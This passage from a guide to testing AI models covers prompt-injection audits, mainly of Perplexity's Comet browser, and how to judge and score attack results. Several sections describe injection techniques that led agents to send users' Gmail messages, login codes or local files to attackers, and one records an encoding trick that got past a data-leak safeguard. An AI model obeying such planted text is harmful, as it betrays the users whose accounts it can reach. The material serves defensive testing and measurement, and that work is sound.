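Together these flaws let a tester take over the platform. The tester could plant the code in a conversation and send an administrator a link to it. When the administrator opened the link, the code sent the session token to the tester, who could then log in as the administrator. According to Quarkslab, this took only one click. The firm demonstrated the published attack on a mock medical assistant to protect its client, and used a substitute model because the original is no longer available. Readers therefore have to rely on the firm's account of the original attack, although the flaws it describes are common.

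Quarkslab mainly recommended treating the model as untrusted and encoding everything it writes before the browser displays it. It also advised limits on scripts and an ownership check on conversations. These are all ordinary controls that don't depend on how a request is worded. Training the model to refuse odd requests would have left the other flaws open to any wording that got past the training.

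Whether testers find a chain of flaws depends on which systems they can see. Nastaj sent a script to a logistics company's support chatbot. In the customer chat, it ran only in Nastaj's own browser, where it could hurt nobody else. But the scope also included the application in which administrators read customers' conversations, and there the script ran in the administrator's browser. An anonymous visitor could therefore have stolen an administrator's session. If only the customer chat had been in scope, the report would have listed a trivial flaw.

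### The Comet audit

Most published accounts of paid tests do not name the client. The best-documented exception is Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet*. Perplexity hired the security firm to test its Comet browser in April 2025, before launch, and the firm published its account in February 2026.

Comet is a web browser with a built-in AI assistant, not a company's internal chatbot. The assistant sits in a sidebar, reads the current page and the browsing history, and can operate the browser much as a person would. It can read text from any website and act inside any account the user has logged in to. The bank's assistant is far less exposed because it reads one folder and opens tickets, but planted text can lead to harmful action by the same route in both.

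Trail of Bits started with a threat model that divided Comet into two trust zones, or areas with different owners and different data to protect. One was the user's computer, with its browser profiles, cookies and browsing data, and the other was Perplexity's servers, which ran the chat and agent sessions. The assistant's tools for fetching pages, controlling the browser and searching the browsing history moved data between the zones. The testers concluded that an attacker who could steer those tools might take private data from accounts the user was logged in to.

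They then settled on four techniques for steering the assistant. The first three imitate something the assistant would normally comply with: instructions on how to summarise the page, a security check, or a message from the system. The fourth imitates a request from the user. In every demonstration, a user asked the assistant to summarise a page that the attacker controlled, and the user's Gmail messages went to the attacker's server.

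| Demonstration | Techniques | How it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Fake CAPTCHA | Fake security check | The page posed as an abuse check and required the agent to copy text from another page, which redirected to Gmail |
| Fragments | Summarising instructions | The page claimed to be split into pieces that the agent had to collect and combine; one piece redirected to Gmail |
| Fragments with a threat | Summarising instructions, fake system message | As above, with a warning that the agent risked being shut down |
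| Security validator | Fake security check, fake system message | A false policy required the agent to submit content for checking before it summarised anything |
| Fake user | Fake user request, summarising instructions | One page granted permission in the user's name, and a second page made use of it |

The attack relied largely on a redirect. The agent requested what looked like another page of the attacker's site. The URL redirected to the user's Gmail mailbox, which loaded because the browser was already logged in. The agent then passed the contents on as if they were part of the task.

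The demonstration with the threat contained three misspelt words, which the testers had typed by accident. When they corrected the spelling, the agent identified the warning as fraudulent and did not act on it. Trail of Bits concluded that the attack needed the errors. The firm doesn't say how many times it ran each version, so the misspellings may only have made the attack more likely to work. A test plan wouldn't normally include misspellings, so without the accident the testers would have recorded a failed attack and might have moved on.

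Trail of Bits made five recommendations to companies that build AI into their products:

- Map the system's trust boundaries and data flows before deployment.
- Keep system instructions, user input and outside content apart, with different rules for each.
- Test regularly with a growing library of injection techniques.
- Give the assistant only the access its job requires.
- Validate, clean and monitor what goes into the model, as with any other untrusted input.

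Limiting access is the easiest advice for an owner to enforce in code. Separating instructions from outside content is harder because a language model receives both in one stream.

Perplexity's security lead, Kyle Polley, said in the article that the work helped the company "identify and close these gaps before launch". The article does not report a retest by Trail of Bits or how many days the audit took, and the only failed attack it mentions is the one with the corrected spelling. The article is strong evidence that the weaknesses existed in April 2025, but much weaker evidence about which of them remained when the product reached users.

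### What others found after launch

Perplexity released Comet to its highest-paying subscribers on 9 July 2025 and made it free for everyone on 2 October, according to PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection*. Outside researchers began reporting weaknesses within weeks of the July release.

The earliest report came from Brave, which makes a rival browser with its own AI assistant. In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib describe an attack that hid instructions in a Reddit comment. When a user asked Comet to summarise the page, the assistant looked up the user's email address in their Perplexity account, requested a one-time login code, read the code in Gmail and posted both as a reply on Reddit. Anyone who saw the reply could take over the account.

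Brave reported the attack on 25 July. Perplexity released a first fix two days later, but Brave retested it the next day and found it incomplete. A further test on 13 August suggested that the patch worked, and Brave published its findings on 20 August. It then added a note that more testing had shown that Perplexity still hadn't fully mitigated "the kind of attack described here". PPC Land quoted Perplexity's head of communications as saying, "This vulnerability is fixed." Both statements may be accurate, because Perplexity could have stopped the demonstrated attack while variations of it still worked, which is likely with a learned guardrail.

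On 27 August the security company LayerX reported an attack that needed no malicious page. Comet treated part of a web address as a request to the assistant, so a crafted link could make it collect emails and calendar entries from its memory and connected services. Perplexity had safeguards against sending out sensitive data, but LayerX got past them by having the assistant encode the data first, which made it look like harmless text. Perplexity replied that it could see no security impact and marked the report "Not Applicable". In *Why AI Browsers Like Perplexity’s Comet Could Make the Web Riskier*, however, Perrigo (2025) reports a spokesperson's statement that LayerX had worded its report poorly and not answered requests for clarification. The spokesperson also said that Perplexity had later found the problem independently and patched it, and that nobody had exploited it.

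ActiveFence, which sells AI security testing, submitted a finding to Perplexity on 16 September. Its *Perplexing* (2025) explains how hidden instructions, first on a web page and then in a Google document, made Comet display a false upgrade notice with a link to a phishing page. Perplexity marked this report "non-applicable" as well, but reclassified it and raised its severity three days after ActiveFence published on 6 October.

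ActiveFence's testers had no inside access to Comet, so they could not confirm why their attacks began to work. Comet blocked their first attempts. After they had sent enough messages to hit a usage limit, the hidden instructions began to work, and they kept working once the limit warnings had stopped. The testers suspected that Comet had switched to a smaller model or was reusing stored answers. If it had switched models, the imaginary bank's test has a gap. The bank lifted the message limit for its testers' accounts, so they would never have attacked a fallback model that takes over when real staff hit the limit.

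Two more reports followed in October. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Chaikin and Sahib hid instructions in faint text on a coloured background, which Comet read when the user took a screenshot and asked about it. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes a calendar invitation that led Comet to open files on the user's own computer and send out their contents. Perplexity rated that problem critical and, in January 2026, blocked the assistant's access to local files in code. Zenity Labs got round the first version by writing the file address differently. On 13 February it confirmed that a second version worked, and rewording the invitation could not get past it.

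| Reported to Perplexity | Finder | Where the attacker's text was | What the attack obtained or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 (paid audit) | Trail of Bits | A page the user asked to summarise | Gmail messages |
| 25 July 2025 | Chaikin and Sahib | A Reddit comment on a page the user asked to summarise | Email address and login code |
| 27 August 2025 | LayerX | A link | Emails and calendar entries |
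| 16 September 2025 | ActiveFence | A web page or Google document | A phishing link in the assistant's answer |
| 1 October 2025 | Chaikin and Sahib | A screenshot | Misuse of the browser's tools |
| 22 October 2025 | Zenity Labs | A calendar invitation | Files on the user's computer |

All the demonstrations in the audit's public account started with a request to summarise a web page. Four of the five later reports used entry points that the account doesn't mention: a link, a document, a screenshot and an invitation. An owner who reads "tested for prompt injection" in a report should therefore ask which of the assistant's inputs the testers tried, and what harmful outcome they were trying to cause. Brave's July finding, however, used the same kind of request as the audit and also ended in the user's mailbox, so testing that route and repairing what the test found had not kept it closed.

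The sequence doesn't prove that Trail of Bits overlooked anything. Perplexity kept changing Comet between April and the later reports, and some features used in the later attacks may not have existed during the audit. The contract's scope is not public, so the firm may have agreed not to test some inputs. No one can calculate a miss rate from the later reports, because researchers who tried and failed had little reason to publish. The audit may well have prevented a worse launch, in which those first email thefts still worked.

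In October 2025, Perplexity's security team called prompt injection "an unsolved problem across the industry", according to PPC Land. The company later released BrowseSafe, a system for finding injections in web pages. The Decoder reports that it detects 91% of them.

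## Deciding what counts as a successful attack

By Thursday evening the bank's testers have 600 transcripts, each with an attack, the assistant's reply and a log of the searches and tickets that followed. To turn these into findings, they need a written success criterion for each goal, a judge to apply it, a check that successful attacks can be repeated, and a severity rating. The judge needs the most care, because a poor one can make a 2% attack success rate look like 31%.

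### Writing the success criterion

According to usd AG, a security team needs to know which manipulations put its own systems at risk, not just that prompt injection is possible. Suppose the hidden text in the bank's pension leaflet tells the assistant to end its answer with the word "sunflower", and it does. This shows that a leaflet can steer the model, but not that the bank can lose anything. If the hidden text instead makes the assistant display a false payroll link, an employee may type a password into the attacker's page, and the bank can weigh that risk against its other problems.

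The sunflower result belongs in the report as an observation, because an assistant that follows instructions in leaflets becomes dangerous once someone gives it a more powerful tool. But it shouldn't count as a success, so the criterion has to describe the consequence. For the payroll link, the testers write that an attempt succeeds if the reply gives the planted address as a place to log in and doesn't warn the reader about it. Without the warning condition, two testers could disagree over a reply that quotes the link as an example of a scam. The testers write the criterion before reading any replies, so that they can't adjust it to suit the results.

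A yes-or-no criterion also leaves less room for adjustment than a graded one. *Scoring attacks*, part of the documentation for Strands Agents, a toolkit for building and testing agents, describes a judge that rates each attack from 0 to 1 and treats 0.3 or more as a breach. That threshold is a default, and raising it can reduce the number of reported breaches even if the assistant hasn't changed.

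Precise criteria can still measure the wrong thing. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives the deliberately silly example of defining bad behaviour as any reply containing the word "hibiscus". It also identifies a less obvious case in a large jailbreak study by Chu and colleagues, which used 160 supposedly forbidden requests, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. The models granted between 31% and 52% of the requests without a jailbreak, which reflects the choice of requests more than the models' safety. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that granting only one of the ten requests in the politics category would clearly break OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were harmless.

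The bank's goal of revealing the system prompt may have the same flaw. Anthropic publishes its own system prompts and doesn't consider their disclosure a cybersecurity risk. The bank should keep that goal only if the prompt contains information the bank wants to protect.

### Rules, people and models as judges

The simplest judge is a rule. Song (2026) recalls in *Scoring Scorers* that Microsoft's attack tool PyRIT began by checking whether a reply contained a password or the word "Sorry". For some of the bank's goals, a rule is still the best judge. The test copy holds invented staff records, so the testers can give each employee a salary figure that appears nowhere else and search every reply for these figures. They can also check the ticket database to see whether the assistant opened a ticket in a colleague's name. These rules rarely raise a false alarm, but the salary search will miss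 a reply such as "just under seventy thousand".

A person can reliably decide whether a reply is abusive, which no rule can do, but reading 600 transcripts takes days, so testers usually ask a language model. Song reports that PyRIT's model judges flagged off-topic replies as harmful and missed harmful content surrounded by disclaimers and polite language. Microsoft's *Refusal Scorer* describes judges giving high harm scores to plain refusals like "Sorry I can't help you build a bomb" because the refusal mentions a bomb.

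To measure such errors, Microsoft had people grade several hundred replies and compared the judges' verdicts with those grades. In the results, listed in *Scorer Metrics*, one judge based on GPT-4o caught 96% of the real successes, and 76% of the replies it flagged were real successes. Another judge using the same model with different instructions caught only 70%, but 89% of its flags were correct. Neither is clearly better, because the choice depends on how the flags will be used. A tester who can check every flag by hand will prefer the first judge, which misses fewer successes.

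### Why most flagged attempts can be false

Three quantities determine how far to trust a flag. The judge's sensitivity, *s*, is the share of real successes that it flags. Its false-positive rate, *f*, is the share of failed attacks that it flags by mistake. The true success share, *v*, is the proportion of attempts that really succeeded. Out of all attempts, the judge correctly flags *vs* and wrongly flags (1 − *v*)*f*, so

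share of flagged attempts that are real = *vs* / (*vs* + (1 − *v*)*f*).

Noumi and colleagues give illustrative, unmeasured values of roughly *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.3 for the pattern-matching judges that come with most attack tools. If the bank's testers ran such a judge over all 600 attempts, and 2% had really succeeded, they would get the following counts.

| | Really succeeded | Really failed | Total |
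|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 11 | 176 | 187 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 412 | 413 |
| Total | 12 | 588 | 600 |

Only about 11 of the judge's 187 flags, or 6%, are real successes. The judge catches most successes, but there are only 12 of them and 588 failures, so its false flags far outnumber its correct ones. Noumi and colleagues had the same problem when an automated test reported many jailbreaks, most of which turned out to be refusals that quoted the harmful phrase.

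The judges Microsoft measured would also do badly at the bank. The GPT-4o judge that caught 96% of successes had an implied false-positive rate of about 28%. About 6% of its flags would be real at the bank, compared with 76% on Microsoft's graded replies, because nearly half of those replies were real successes, against one in fifty at the bank. Better guardrails make successes rarer, so a larger share of a judge's flags will be false. A testing firm that advertises its judge's precision should therefore say how common successes were in the data behind the figure.

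When successful attacks are rare, correcting for the judge's errors with arithmetic is unreliable, so somebody has to read the flagged transcripts. The expected flag rate is *vs* + (1 − *v*)*f*, where *v* is the true success rate, *s* is the share of successes the judge flags, and *f* is the share of failures it flags. Solving for *v* gives the flag rate minus *f*, divided by *s* − *f*. With 187 flags in 600 attempts and the true *f* of 0.30, this gives the right answer of 2%. But testers who believed *f* was 0.28 would get 5%, and testers who believed it was 0.31 would get 0.3%. Nobody is likely to know *f* exactly enough to rule out errors of that size.

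False positives can also hide real weaknesses. Song says that PyRIT's multi-message attacks end as soon as the judge reports success. If the judge mistakes a refusal for a success on the third message, the tool never sends the fourth, which might have worked. Strands Agents limits errors in the final score by using a lightweight check to decide when to stop and a separate judge to score the whole conversation, but this doesn't resume attacks that stopped too early.

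### Adding a second judge

Reading 187 transcripts at three minutes each takes more than nine hours, over half the time the bank's testers set aside for reproducing findings and writing the report. A language model that reviews only the flagged attempts can reduce the number a person has to read. Noumi and colleagues give the example of a reviewer with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a false-positive rate of 0.1. At the bank, such a reviewer would keep about 9 of the 11 real successes and 18 of the 176 false ones. A person could then read the remaining 27 transcripts, a third of them real successes, in under an hour and a half.

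In exchange for the saving, testers miss about three of the 12 attempts that worked. The pattern-matching judge misses one, and the reviewer misses about two more. To miss fewer, testers can skip the reviewer for the goals with the worst consequences and read every flagged attempt themselves.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the pattern-matching judge's. If the reviewer instead repeated the flag on 60% of the attempts it saw and judged the rest independently, it would pass about 113 false flags and 10 real ones, so 8% of the flags it passed would be real. If it always repeated the flag, it would add nothing. Noumi and colleagues warn that judges tend to fail on the same replies when they come from the same family of models and differ only in their instructions. They advise using a different provider, a different kind of evidence or a rule the assistant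 can't fake. The bank's ticket database is a good example, because it doesn't depend on how anyone reads the reply.

A language model used as a judge is also vulnerable to prompt injection. If a leaflet makes the assistant write "this response is safe" in its reply, the judge reads that too. Noumi and colleagues recommend clearly marking the transcript as data when passing it to the judge. Like spotlighting, this lowers the risk but doesn't remove it.

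### Replies without a verdict

The opposite error makes an assistant look safer than it is. Noumi and colleagues found that many attack tools, including PyRIT, record an attempt as a failed attack when the connection fails, the judging model refuses to read the transcript, or the reply stops halfway. They expect these attempts to include more than their share of real successes, because a reply that is going wrong is more likely to trigger a block. If 40% of real successes never got a verdict, a judge that catches 90% of the successes it scores would catch only 54% of all real successes.

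Some blocked replies are failed attacks. If the bank's own filter stops a reply before the employee sees it, a guardrail has worked. Microsoft describes a PyRIT judge that treats every fully blocked reply as a refusal without reading it. That seems right for a goal like insulting a colleague, but it could be badly wrong for the ticket goals, because the assistant may have opened the ticket before the filter blocked its reply. The testers therefore check the ticket database for every attempt at a ticket goal, whatever appeared on the screen. If the judge's provider blocked the transcript, the testers learn nothing about the assistant from the block and should record no verdict.

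The UK AI Security Institute's testing tool, Inspect, excludes missing verdicts from its accuracy score, according to the institute's *Scoring Policy*. In the policy's example, a run has one correct answer, one incorrect answer, one scoring error and one answer that the judge failed to grade. Inspect reports an accuracy of 0.5 from the two graded answers and records the other two separately. But when testers repeat an input, Inspect by default averages the graded repeats and drops the rest before counting. An attack sent five times, with one refusal and four missing verdicts, would appear as fully graded and fully resisted.

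Leaving attempts without a verdict out of the total is better than counting them as failures, but it still assumes that they succeeded at the same rate as the rest. Suppose the bank's testers confirm 9 successes and have no verdict on 40 other attempts. The success rate is 1.5% if all 40 failed and 8.2% if all 40 succeeded. The report should give both figures, or a person should review the 40 attempts.

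### Reproducing a success

For the rest of the example, the testers have resolved the missing verdicts and confirmed 9 successes. On Friday they resend each successful attack from a fresh session, to rule out causes such as a leaflet left over from an earlier attempt. Failing to reproduce a bug under the same conditions casts doubt on it in ordinary software, but it doesn't disprove a successful attack on a language model, because an attack that works once in fifty tries will usually fail five times in a row. The testers keep the full transcript with the model version, settings and logs, so a reader can confirm what happened even if the attack never works again.

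The results of a whole test can also vary between runs. Noumi and colleagues report that two of their customers reran the same automated scan on unchanged code and got different numbers of findings. The researchers suggest comparing runs by how much their lists of findings overlap and keeping a transcript for audit. They also advise assigning severity from a fixed table, since letting a model choose it adds more variation.

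After reproduction, the testers group the nine successes into three findings.

| Goal | Successful attempts | Wordings that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Show the user a false payroll link | 5 of 50 | 2 of 10 |
| Write abuse about a colleague | 3 of 50 | 3 of 10 |
| Copy confidential text into a ticket | 1 of 50 | 1 of 10 |

### What an attack success rate measures

An attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed, for a stated set of goals, attack methods, number of tries and judge. For the bank, that is 9 of 600, or 1.5%. But Chouldechova and colleagues point out that published rates usually give the share of *goals* that attackers achieved, and that studies differ on when a goal counts as achieved. If one success in fifty tries is enough, attackers achieved 3 of 12 goals against the bank's assistant, or 25%. A tester who counted wordings would report 6 of 120, or 5%. All three figures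 come from the same week of testing, and a reader who sees only a percentage can't tell what was counted.

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates, which are estimates of an underlying probability. First, the rates must estimate the same kind of probability, a condition the researchers call conceptual coherence. Comparing the two-year survival rate of patients on a new drug with the three-year rate of patients on an old one would fail this condition, even in a very large trial. Second, the estimates must be accurate, which the researchers call measurement validity. This depends on whether the attack goals represent what the owner cares about and on how often the judge is wrong.

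Chouldechova and colleagues' main example is a study by Huang and colleagues, who reported an 89% success rate for their own jailbreak and 31% for an established one. They generated 392 replies per goal for the new jailbreak, eight at each of 49 combinations of model settings, and judged the most promising one, but generated only one reply for the established jailbreak. An attack with a 1% chance per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries, so most of the gap could come from the number of tries. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on the Llama 2 models, the success rate for a single reply stayed near 20% at most settings, but the rate for the best of 49 replies rose as the settings made the output more random.

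Buyers can make the same mistake with audit reports. Suppose the bank is choosing between two assistants, Alder and Birch, whose vendors' reports give attack success rates of 4% and 34%. Both reports cover the same 100 goals, but Alder's testers tried each goal once, while Birch's tried each goal ten times and counted it as achieved if any try worked. Two equally weak assistants would be expected to produce these results, because if every try had an independent 4% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten would be 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about 34%.

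They don't prove that the assistants are equal, however. Birch might have 34 goals on which every try succeeds and 66 on which none does, which would make it far weaker than Alder on a single try. If Birch's testers recorded each attempt, the bank can settle this by counting only the first try at each goal. Without that record, no calculation can make the two percentages comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues reran experiments because other researchers' logs lacked this detail.

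Even when the goals and number of tries match, the judge can make two systems' results differ. In another of the researchers' examples, attacks succeed in exactly half of all attempts on each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. But it flags 90% of successes and 30% of failures on one system, and 76% and 16% on the other, so the reported success rates are 60% and 46%. Real judges' errors also vary by system. In a jailbreak study the researchers cite, judges often mistook safe behaviour by the model Claude 2.1 for harmful behaviour but rarely made that mistake with other models. The researchers recommend checking a judge's accuracy separately for each system and each attack method.

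None of this weakens the bank's three findings. Chouldechova and colleagues exclude tests that only aim to show that a failure can happen, and a confirmed transcript shows that regardless of how many attempts the testers made.

### Rating severity

Each finding needs a severity rating, and the obvious choice is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Software makers already list prompt injection alongside other vulnerabilities. GCVE's *CWE-1427 Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page in a public vulnerability database, has 19 entries, the latest from October 2026.

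CVSS suits assistants in one respect, because it supports requiring a demonstrated consequence. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) tells analysts to limit the impact to an outcome they are confident an attacker can achieve, which excludes the sunflower example. But CVSS measures harm as loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, and abusive output about a colleague doesn't fit any of these well. Barlow's *Beyond CVSS* (2026), written for the bug-bounty company Intigriti, similarly argues that CVSS works because ordinary bugs have a stable, measurable effect on a system, whereas an AI agent can produce harmful output while remaining technically secure.

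The confidential text that reached a ticket once in fifty tries is a harder case. The CVSS metric Attack Complexity "does not relate to the amount of time or attempts" an attacker needs, according to FIRST. Another metric, Attack Requirements, comes closer, because an assessor can set it to "present" for an attack that depends on winning a race between two processes and may need several launches. A model's random choices resemble such a race, so "present" seems the best fit for the bank's finding. But the metric has only two values, so an attack that works once in two tries could get the same rating.

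OWASP has proposed an extension for agents, the Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). An assessor starts with a flaw's CVSS score and adds a fraction of the difference between that score and 10. The fraction depends on ten features of the agent, such as its autonomy, tools and memory, and on whether a working exploit exists. In one OWASP example, a flaw's score rises from 2.1 to 7.1. That matches a feature total of 6.5 out of 10 and the 0.97 multiplier for a flaw with a known demonstration, since (10 − 2.1) × 0.65 × 0.97 is about 5.0. OWASP then advises limiting what the agent can do, because fixing the technical flaw alone would barely lower the score.

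One of the ten features is unpredictable behaviour, which raises the score. This makes sense as a general warning about the agent, but the formula doesn't include a measured success rate. Two attacks on the same assistant with the same CVSS score get the same AIVSS score, even if one works once in fifty tries and the other almost every time. OWASP's ten worked examples don't help, because they all set Attack Requirements to "none".

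Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale came out of a dispute in June 2026. According to the US think tank CNAS (2026), the Commerce Department restricted access to Claude Fable 5 because of reports that researchers had jailbroken it, while the severity of the jailbreak remained contested. The scale runs from 0 to 4 and is based on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily attackers can discover it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0 regardless of the other three factors.

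By that standard, the bank's payroll link and its leaked text would probably score 0, because neither teaches anyone to hack. The scale measures how much a model helps attackers in general, which matters more to a model maker than to a bank. Its treatment of unreliable jailbreaks is still worth adopting. The score falls if an attacker needs expert judgement to pick the useful outputs from many bad ones, but assessors may raise the final level if a single output is severe enough, even when the technique rarely works.

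The bank's testers could apply the same reasoning by rating the consequence as if the attack had succeeded and reporting the measured success rate beside it. Their report would then list the leaked text as a serious breach of confidentiality that occurred in 1 of 50 attempts. If the two were combined into one score, a low success rate could hide a serious harm, and the bank would have to guess whether the score reflected the severity or the success rate.

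## What a clean result proves

The bank's testers confirmed nine successful attacks across three of the twelve goals. All 450 attempts on the other nine goals failed. The bank would like to tell its auditors that the assistant resists those attacks, but that claim is much harder to support than the three findings.

### One confirmed failure

A single confirmed success proves that the tested version of the assistant has the weakness, but it is poor evidence of how often the weakness appears. The bank's assistant copied confidential text into a ticket once in 50 attempts, which at 95% confidence fits any leak rate from about 0.05% to 10.6%, or roughly one in 2,000 attempts to one in ten.

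The proof also applies only to the model version, system prompt and filters that the testers attacked. If the bank changes any of them, the old transcript is evidence only of how the assistant behaved before the change.

### Fixed controls

Fuzzing tests software by sending it huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether any makes it fail. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) contrasts fuzzing with verification, in which a tool reasons about the code itself. If a verifier finishes without finding a counterexample, the flaw is absent for every input, but a flaw may still exist when a fuzzer finds nothing, however long the fuzzer ran.

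Testers can come close to formally verifying a simple fixed control, though few companies would formally verify a staff assistant. Suppose the bank's search index labels each document "all staff", "managers" or "HR", and returns it only to roles on that label's list. With three roles and three labels, testers can try all nine combinations directly against the index, then read the rule to confirm that nothing else affects the outcome. The rule doesn't depend on how a question is worded, so a clever paraphrase can't get around it.

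A clean result still leaves some doubt. Somebody may have saved a grievance file under "all staff", and then the access rule works correctly but the file leaks. The bank's testers can also read the search settings but not the source code, so they have to assume the software follows its settings. Böhme gives the example of a hacker who stole 31 million dollars from the Ethereum platform in July 2017 by exploiting a flaw in the implementation of a protocol that had passed formal verification.

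A learned guardrail has no written rule that testers can inspect. Suppose the bank adds a sentence to the system prompt to stop the ticket leak, but the leak still occurs in 2% of attempts. A retest of 50 attempts would have a 36% chance of finding no leak.

### The bound from zero successes

For a learned guardrail, a clean result is a sample of the assistant's behaviour, and a sample supports only a limit on the success rate. The limit is easy to derive. Suppose each attempt succeeds with some unknown probability *p*, and no attempt affects another. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is large, that is very unlikely to happen. The usual cut-off is the value of *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

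(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If all 600 of the bank's attempts had failed, the formula would give an upper limit of 0.498%, or about one success in 200 attempts. The limit is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who report no complications. A surgeon with 100 uneventful operations can rule out a complication rate above about 3%, but not one of 2%.

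"95% confidence" means that if the true rate were above 0.5%, fewer than one in twenty such tests would come out clean. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 0.5%. That chance would also depend on what the reader had reason to believe before the test.

| True success rate per attempt | Chance that 600 attempts all fail | Expected successes in 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
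| 1 in 100 | 0.2% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 200 | 4.9% | 500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 55% | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94% | 10 |

An attack that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts would go undetected in the bank's test more often than not, but an attacker who could make 100,000 attempts would succeed about 100 times. The bank would need 2,995 attempts without a success, about five times as many as it bought, to lower the limit to 1 in 1,000.

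The bank's actual result is weaker than the imagined one. Each of the nine clean goals had only 50 attempts, so the limit on each goal's success rate is 5.8%. Pooling the 450 attempts gives a limit of 0.66%, but only on the average across the nine goals. If one goal had a rate of 5% and the other eight had a rate of zero, the average would be 0.56%, which is within that limit. The bank would also be picking these nine goals because they came out clean, which makes the pooled figure look better than it should. For all nine limits to hold together with 95% confidence, each must rise to about 9.9%. These figures cover only successes that the judge would have recognised.

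### How far a clean result should change a reader's mind

A limit on *p* doesn't tell the bank how much more it should trust the assistant after the test than before. For that, Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses a likelihood ratio. The reader sets up two rival descriptions of the system, one with an unacceptable success rate and one with an acceptable rate, and asks how probable the observed result is under each. For a clean result the ratio is

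[(1 − unacceptable rate) / (1 − acceptable rate)]ⁿ.

The reader multiplies their earlier odds by this ratio to get the new odds. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near zero means the result is strong evidence for the safer description.

Kaur calculates the figures for 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used public list of harmful requests. Each calculation compares one rate with half that rate. The table converts the ratios into probabilities for a reader who started at 50%.

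| Rates compared | Chance of the worse rate after no successes | Chance of the worse rate after exactly one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 7% | 13% |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 44% | 61% |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 49% | 66% |

A clean result over 520 attempts is good evidence against a failure rate of 1%. The likelihood ratio is about 0.07, because an assistant that fails once in 100 attempts would be very unlikely to get through all of them without failing. The same result is very weak evidence against a failure rate of 0.1%, where the ratio is 0.77.

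That 0.77 depends partly on Kaur's choice to compare a rate with half of itself, since two similar rates are hard to tell apart. But the clean result is still weak evidence when the comparison is with an assistant that never fails. The ratio for a rate of 1 in 1,000 is then 0.999⁵²⁰, or 0.59, which lowers the reader's probability for that rate only from 50% to 37%.

The first row of the table correctly shows that a test with one success also makes the *safer* description more likely. On average, 520 attempts would produce about five successes at a rate of 1% and between two and three at a rate of 0.5%, so a single success fits the lower rate better. Kaur concludes that a clean result can be stronger evidence than one observed failure, by a factor of 1.4 at this rate. This is less surprising given that both results support the safer description.

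A clean result concerns only how often the assistant fails. A bank that forbids any leak of an HR case file also asks whether the assistant can leak one at all, which Kaur treats as a separate question. One reproduced leak is stronger evidence on that question than any number of failed attempts. If a testing procedure has only a 1% chance of raising a false alarm, a reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the weakness exists by 100, whereas a clean result for a rare weakness barely changes them.

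How strong the evidence must be depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose the bank thinks deploying a weak assistant would be 100 times as bad as delaying a sound one, and starts from even odds. By Kaur's rule, it needs a clean result that shifts the odds by a factor of 100. That takes 915 attempts when comparing 1% with 0.5%, and 9,204 when comparing 0.1% with 0.05%.

### When a failed attack is no evidence

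The success rate in these formulas depends on both the assistant and the attack method. Kaur therefore rewrites the ratio using *q*₁, the chance that the method succeeds against an unsafe system, and *q*₀, the chance that it succeeds against a safe one. If the method fails in all *n* independent runs, the ratio is [(1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀)]ⁿ.

If a method breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, one failed attack shifts the odds by a factor of nine towards safety. Prompts from a fixed list that succeed 1 in 1,000 times against unsafe systems and 1 in 2,000 times against safe ones would need to fail roughly 4,400 times to shift the odds as far. A method that breaks 90% of both rarely fails, but failure is equally unlikely against either kind of system, so the ratio is exactly 1 and the odds don't change. If the rates are 90% and 85%, even five independent failures shift the odds less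 than one failure of the first method. Kaur chose these rates for illustration and did not measure them.

A system can be called safe even if one attack breaks it nine times in ten, as long as "safe" means something wider than resisting that attack, for example that outsiders rarely get confidential data out. Long coaxing might get almost any assistant to write something rude, whether or not its data is well protected. If a bank's testers try this one afternoon and fail, the bank has learned nothing about how well its HR files are protected.

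The opposite problem is probably more common in commissioned tests. Generic attacks that rarely work on any system also succeed at nearly equal rates against safe and unsafe ones, so their failure proves just as little. Kaur recommends a positive control, a reference system known to have the weakness. The bank's testers could easily build one by switching off the input filter on a second copy of the assistant and deleting the prohibitions from its system prompt, then send it the same 120 wordings. If the attacks fail there too, their failure against the real configuration is no evidence that the filter or the prompt works. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely have such reference models but almost never report how often their attacks succeed against them.

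### Independence, adaptation and real attackers

The formulas treat the attempts as independent, but the bank's 600 attempts are 120 wordings sent five times each. Success seems to depend on the wording, since all five successes with the false payroll link came from two of its ten wordings.

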